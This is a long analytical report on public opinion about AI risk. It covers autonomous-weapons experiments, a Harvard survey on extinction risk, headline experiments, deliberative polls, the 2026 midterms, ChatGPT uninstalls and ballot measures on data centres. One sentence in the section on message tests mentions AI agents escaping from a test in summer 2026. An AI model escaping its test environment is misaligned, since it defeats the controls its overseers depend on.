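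In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament judged both versions in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. This is odd, because MPs put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat at about 39% in both versions and didn't think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down from one. Seeing both versions may also have made MPs feel that they ought to answer them differently.

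### The influence of science fiction

Opponents of a ban sometimes blame films for the public's dislike of autonomous weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey experiment, described on Good Authority. In the title of their 2018 paper in International Studies Quarterly, they answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether science fiction affects political fact.

Researchers can't easily tell how much films affect views on autonomous weapons because they can't control which films people have seen. They can remind some respondents of a film and not others, but that measures only the effect of the reminder. If fans of films about murderous robots are more opposed to autonomous weapons, the films may have frightened them, or they may like such films because they already distrusted machines.

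Fictional ideas about autonomous weapons are widespread. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States and found that stories from English-language popular culture were familiar in all four countries. India and Japan also had distinct local stories. Most respondents knew little about the weapons, but leaned against them and wanted regulation.

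Schwartz and Horowitz expected films to make people fear an accidental nuclear launch, and the British public thought automation made one more likely. MPs have presumably seen the same films, but automation made no significant difference to their estimates of the risk. Other knowledge, or confidence that governments test their weapons properly, may easily outweigh any effect the films have.

### What hypothetical scenarios leave out

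Scenarios usually give people facts that nobody would have in a real war. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told respondents how often each drone had hit civilians by mistake. An army that published such figures would have an interest in making its weapons look good, and journalists would soon investigate the places it had bombed. Neither they nor Horowitz included a group that was told instead that autonomous weapons make more mistakes, or a group that heard conflicting claims and had to decide which to believe.

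People don't always accept the stated facts. In the Japanese scenario, using autonomous weapons couldn't increase civilian deaths, but 37% of respondents said that it would. Only 41% of them would use the weapons, compared with 78% of those who expected fewer civilian deaths. Some may have misread the scenario, and others may have answered from their general opinion of such weapons. If this happened in other experiments, the measured effects understate how much people would change their minds if they believed the stated facts. But a government would face the same disbelief, so the smaller measured effects may be more realistic.

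Most of these scenarios also compare a machine that decides alone with a weapon under full human control. They leave out cases in which an officer has a few seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, which are closer to how armed forces have used AI so far. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) partly addresses this gap with three American experiments that varied the degree of autonomy. It also examines how much people blame the drone's operator when civilians die by mistake.

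Choosing a drone for one strike is a different decision from voting on a treaty. A person could want the commander in Nigeria to use the more accurate machine and still want to ban such machines everywhere, because she expects dictators to buy them or thinks they would make wars easier to start. In *AI on the Battlefield*, competition from other countries increased support for developing the weapons but did not affect support for international cooperation to limit AI in war.

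## Experiments and public discussions on danger from AI

Many people change their minds about an autonomous weapon when they learn how often it hits civilians. No such rate is available for human extinction from AI, so researchers have used arguments to test how firm people's opinions about that danger are. They have surveyed people before and after a talk, shown them headlines, and brought them together for days of discussion.

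### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

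Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on 89 attendees who answered surveys both before and after the event. In total, 129 attendees answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

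The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper presents as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because a few people changing their answers can move the median by a whole range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

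Confidence in these estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

Estimates of the risk rose most among people who said they had heard little about the subject before.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
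|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, and they were experts by their own description.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would occur less than once in 5,000 times. Something about the evening changed their answers, but the survey can't show what. It may have been Soares's arguments, the mood of the room, the extra hour of thinking about the question, or a wish to give the answer the speaker was hoping for, although the survey was anonymous. To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed a comparison group, such as people chosen at random to hear a talk on another subject and answer the same questions.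 Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have left because they were unconvinced.

The pattern by familiarity may also be unreliable because Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard beforehand. By then, people who had just changed their minds might well have underestimated how much they had known.

Even with a comparison group, the audience wouldn't be typical, because people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%, about a third of this audience's starting figure. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement about a global priority.

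People who had heard a great deal about the danger did not start the evening with significantly higher estimates than people who had heard a little. If these arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who knew them best should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or the newcomers who chose to attend were unusually worried. A second survey six months later would have helped to decide between these explanations.

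### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics object that such talks draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about people, false news and fake pornography. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people can only worry so much, those who fear extinction will worry less about these present harms.

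Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

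The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, rather than distracting people from those harms.

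The second experiment gives critics a little support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual test for significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the fall just missed significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The paper's title is therefore a bit too firm. The headlines may have reduced the weight people gave to present harms, but any such effect was small and didn't appear consistently.

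In every group, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both, if they happened, as about equally significant. Taken literally, this means that misinformation would be as serious as the end of humanity. Most people probably didn't take the question literally, which is another reason to be cautious about polls in which large shares say that AI could wipe everyone out.

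*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is fair if the claim is about what the public worries about. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

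The objection that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms also applies to institutions. A person can worry about both more easily than a parliamentary committee can find time for both or a foundation can fund both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This version of the objection needs evidence that talk of extinction caused the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the common account that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Budgets and regulators' agendas would be better evidence on this than another survey.

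### Which warnings work

Two message tests from 2025 and 2026 point in different directions on whether warnings of catastrophe work, largely because they measured different things.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans to answer questions before and after reading a packet of articles. Ninety-seven of them read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic dangers, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the change in views on society and 37 for the change on safety testing. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if opinion changed than if it didn't, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change and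 not the change's size.

The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the articles, was inconclusive. The questions about control and safety testing also differed between the first and second surveys, which could explain some of the change in answers about testing. Another 718 people had read neutral articles and answered the same surveys, so comparing the two groups would have accounted for the different questions. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 only with their own earlier answers, so this result, like the Harvard one, lacks a comparison group.

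Researchers randomly assigned people to read different wordings to test their main question, whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. Some people read that nobody understands how language models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Such wording choices made little or no difference to most answers. An article's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it makes the software sound like a person, at least after a single reading.

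Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI people find compelling. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

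The test compared messages with each other, so a message that lost may still persuade people. A voter could find a warning about her job more compelling than one about extinction and be moved by both. The test also didn't record whether anyone changed an opinion or signed a petition. Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the result for the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, recommend campaigning on jobs and children, and their result supports that as a choice of slogan. The study was done before the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test and made loss of control less abstract.

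### What happens when people discuss AI for days

*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers poll a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then poll them again. The second poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to study the issue.

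The largest public discussion of AI with survey figures from before and after took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, organised it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, while a control group of 1,108 answered both surveys without any discussion. The participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, each with arguments for and against. One was about whether a chatbot should have to tell users that it is a bot.

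The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries. In the United States it went from 49.8% to 54.4%, and in Spain, where the change was largest, from 65.8% to 74.6%. These figures do not subtract any change in the control group. Many participants also seem to have tried a chatbot between the surveys, since the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 12 points. Some of the rise in positive views may therefore have come from using chatbots rather than discussing them.

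YouGov drew its interviewees from opt-in panels, and fewer than one in ten of those it first interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results, but not by interest in technology, which may have made people willing to give up a weekend. About 39% of those invited to the discussions attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the two groups may have differed in enthusiasm by the end even if they started out alike.

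A Belgian citizens' panel in 2024 changed opinions much more. Its organisers posted 16,200 invitations to random addresses, received 1,170 replies and chose 60 people, with extra places for young people. Over three weekends in Brussels, the panel tried out 15 uses of AI, questioned experts and wrote a vision for Europe. Missions Publiques, a firm that runs such panels, reported the average agreement scores in the table, on a scale from 1 to 5.

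| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The organisers warn that the figures apply only to the panel's members. There was no control group, and the members already rated AI's usefulness at 4.9 out of 5 at the start, so they were not hard to persuade. Still, their fear of job losses fell by 1.4 points, a very large drop, while American polls show that fear growing.

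People can still have reservations about AI after discussing it. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in an event that Stanford ran with six companies, including Microsoft and Meta. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing an action. Most Americans want a similar human check on AI weapons. *AI, good servant, bad master*, from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, describes a citizens' assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland that met over two weekends the same month. According to the assembly's report, which EPFL published, members saw immense potential in AI but wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use it.

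### Comparing the designs

Only random assignment shows cause, and of these studies Hoes and Gilardi's uses it best. Their headlines are also the most like ordinary news, though outside an experiment people choose what to read and keep reading it for years. The headline experiments, the Harvard survey and the American reading test all recorded answers in a single sitting, so none shows whether a change lasted even a week.

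Deliberative polls come closest to showing what informed people would think, but the results depend on what the briefing covers. The Harvard audience heard an argument that AI could cause human extinction and became more worried. Participants at Meta's event compared chatbot features, and the Belgians began with demonstrations. Both groups became more favourable. The groups were considering different subjects, so these results don't conflict. But they don't show that people in general fear AI less, or more, once they understand it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that these polls show the will of a hypothetical public, and that participants can choose only among options the organisers have set.

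A deliberative poll on loss of control would be more useful than another on chatbots, but the briefing would be hard to write. It would have to include expert estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and AI researchers' estimates vary with the wording of the question.

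## What people do about their worries

What people do is a useful check on whether they mean what they tell pollsters, because deleting an app, switching parties or sitting through a council meeting is at least a little harder than answering a survey. The check works best for dangers that people can avoid by themselves. If someone says a bridge is about to collapse and drives over it every morning, we can doubt that she believes it. But someone who thinks AI may wipe out humanity faces the same danger whether or not she closes her ChatGPT account.

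### Using AI while distrusting it

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and had over a billion monthly users worldwide by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Over almost the same period, concern about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's polls of Americans.

In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they used AI and what effect they expected it to have on society. The table gives percentages.

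| Experience of AI | Share of all adults | Expect mostly or entirely good effects | Expect mostly or entirely bad effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22 | 39 | 26 |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43 | 14 | 51 |
| Have only seen others use it | 17 | 4 | 62 |
| Neither | 14 | 2 | 60 |

Regular users are the only group that expects more good than bad. Still, inexperience doesn't explain most of the pessimism, because about six in ten pessimists have tried AI. Multiplying the columns shows that, of the 47 in every 100 Americans who expect bad effects, about 28 have used it.

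Higher approval of AI among regular users doesn't show that using it makes people approve of it. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and the 40 who like it keep using it while the 60 who don't give up. A later poll would find that regular users like AI and occasional users don't, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Other differences between the groups could also explain the pattern. College graduates are more likely than others to have used AI (73% to 60%), and better-educated Americans also tend to view it more favourably. YouGov found that 28% of very conservative people use AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people, and conservatives expect better effects from it.

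If using AI made people approve of it, opinion should have improved as AI spread, but it got worse. This isn't decisive, because bad news about AI could have outweighed good experiences with it. A researcher could settle the question by giving AI subscriptions to randomly chosen people who don't use AI, then comparing their opinions a few months later with those of non-users who didn't get one.

People also use tools they have doubts about because they find them handy or their employer expects it. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who was impatient with talk of keeping up with China, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She is also deeply concerned about what it does to children. Someone who uses AI regularly finds it worth the trouble but may still not think it is safe.

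### Voting in the midterms

In an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, less than 1% called them the most important issue in deciding that vote, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that is wary of AI regulation.

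Both figures can be right, because a voter can call any number of issues major but only one the most important. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. The shares for all 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. When Gallup ranked 11 issues, AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of only climate change, according to the Cato Institute.

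NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence would both have said "major factor". CNN's exit poll apparently didn't offer AI as a choice at all. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists six top concerns, from the economy at 39% to crime at 3%, and they add up to 100%.

A worry about AI decides a vote only if the candidates differ on AI, the voter knows how they differ, and the difference matters more to the voter than everything else about the candidates. These conditions are hard to meet. Most Republicans in the exit polls, for example, didn't want a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

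Several candidates campaigned against data centres and won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, in a state Trump had carried three times. Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated the Republican governor of Texas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents results like these as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry.

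But Democrats did very well in general. They took both houses of Congress, and Trump's approval was 38% in the exit polls that CBS News (2026) reported. When a party wins in so many places, every theme its candidates used seems to have helped them win. Better evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). People who opposed local data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. Still, people who had already turned against the Republicans over prices or the Iran war may then have taken up the Democrats' complaints about data centres.

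The race closest to a vote on the dangers of AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and made AI safety central to his campaign, lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* explains why the result does not show that voters rejected his cause. Lasher was the favourite from the start and had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. He also promised in his victory speech not to take cues from the AI companies, so a voter worried about AI could have been comfortable with either candidate.

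Counting midterm wins by the groups that spent money over AI isn't much help in judging public opinion. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, supported 17 candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, supported 48, and 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's candidates did better largely because so many of them were in safe seats.

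### Deleting ChatGPT

On Friday 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), an analyst at the market research firm Sensor Tower, reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday. Uninstalls normally change by about 9% from day to day, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*.

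A 295% rise means there were almost four times as many uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 deleted the app on Friday, for example, only about four in 1,000 did so on Saturday.

New downloads changed much less. Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*, reports Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads changed more, rising 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. They doubled in two days, and Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store. Another firm, Appfigures, put Saturday's rise at 88%. The firms may disagree because both sets of figures are estimates.

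Some of the anger was clearly about the deal. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday. Sam Altman admitted that the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI began amending it.

It is harder to say which part of the deal people minded. Someone who deleted ChatGPT may have cared only about mass surveillance or only about autonomous weapons. Others had older complaints. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT had begun in early February over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the use of ChatGPT-based tools by immigration enforcement, according to The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026). The United States also went to war with Iran that Saturday. Many of Claude's new users may simply have been curious after a week of headlines. The analytics firm Similarweb put Claude's weekly American downloads at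 about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that the dispute might not be the only cause.

The app figures stop after a few days, so they don't show whether the people who left stayed away. By June, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen below half for the first time. Sunil (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*, attributes this to competition from Claude and Google's Gemini. An app can also lose market share while gaining users.

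Even a lasting boycott would be weak evidence that people fear AI, since a person who replaces ChatGPT with Claude is still using AI. The switch shows that she prefers one company's conduct to the other's, and it costs almost nothing because both have free versions. In YouGov's March poll, people who expected bad effects from AI supported companies' right to restrict military use of AI by 52% to 18%, while those who expected good effects were split. But many of the pessimists rarely or never use AI, so they had no app to delete. OpenAI's head of hardware gave up much more by resigning in protest at the deal (Atlantic Council, 2026).

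### Petitions and data centres

About 50,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's letter against superintelligence. Even if all of them were American, they would be only about one American adult in 5,000, whereas 27% of voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most people have probably never come across the letter, so the gap doesn't show that worried people are unwilling to sign, even though signing takes only a minute. The number of signatures depends on how many people the organisers reached, so it isn't a measure of what share of them agreed.

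Employees have more leverage than the public because companies need them, though their views don't show what the public thinks. They asked for ways to slow AI down in their July letter, and they have also influenced how the industry spends its money. NDTV Profit reports that after Bores's defeat, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to Brockman's funding of Leading the Future that he backed out of giving another $25 million.

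Local opposition to data centres is by far the largest form of collective action connected with AI. It blocked 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a study cited by the Atlantic Council. Some disputes have led to arrests and reports of threats, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In November 2026, there were 47 measures on local ballots. Voters in 44 places chose restrictions and voters in one did not. Two results were still pending when WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) was published.

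Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists their results. The city of Hubbard banned all data centres with 76% of the vote. Piqua banned large ones with 67% and removed three city commissioners. The 11 proposed bans won an average of about 73%, according to WOWO, but in an Ohio Northern University poll released in October, only 55% of Ohio adults said they opposed data centres in their communities. The ballot results probably exaggerate statewide opposition, because measures get onto the ballot where opponents are numerous and organised.

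Most of this opposition has little to do with AI escaping human control. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, and the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, including water supplies
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise
- 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry
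- 10% mentioned the cost of electricity and other utilities

Only the third of these is about AI itself, and it covers much more than danger. The low figure for electricity bills is surprising, since WVXU found that electricity costs were central to the campaigns in Ohio. American electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Bills may matter more to people where a data centre is about to be built, or people may name the environment first but also have their bills in mind.

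The wording of some measures also points to local motives. Grove City now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, whatever its purpose. Perry's voters required developers who want tax breaks to post a bond backing their promises about jobs and tax revenue, but didn't ban data centres. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she doesn't oppose AI in general.

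A local ban would also be a poor defence against dangerous AI. It protects the neighbours from noise, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model there. People who fear superintelligence might still vote for a ban if they hope enough local bans will slow the whole industry. Senator Sanders has used the results to argue for a national ban.

People's opinions of AI and of data centres are connected. In CBS's exit polls, voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, and those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Dislike of AI may turn people against data centres, but fighting a local data centre could also lead people to dislike AI.
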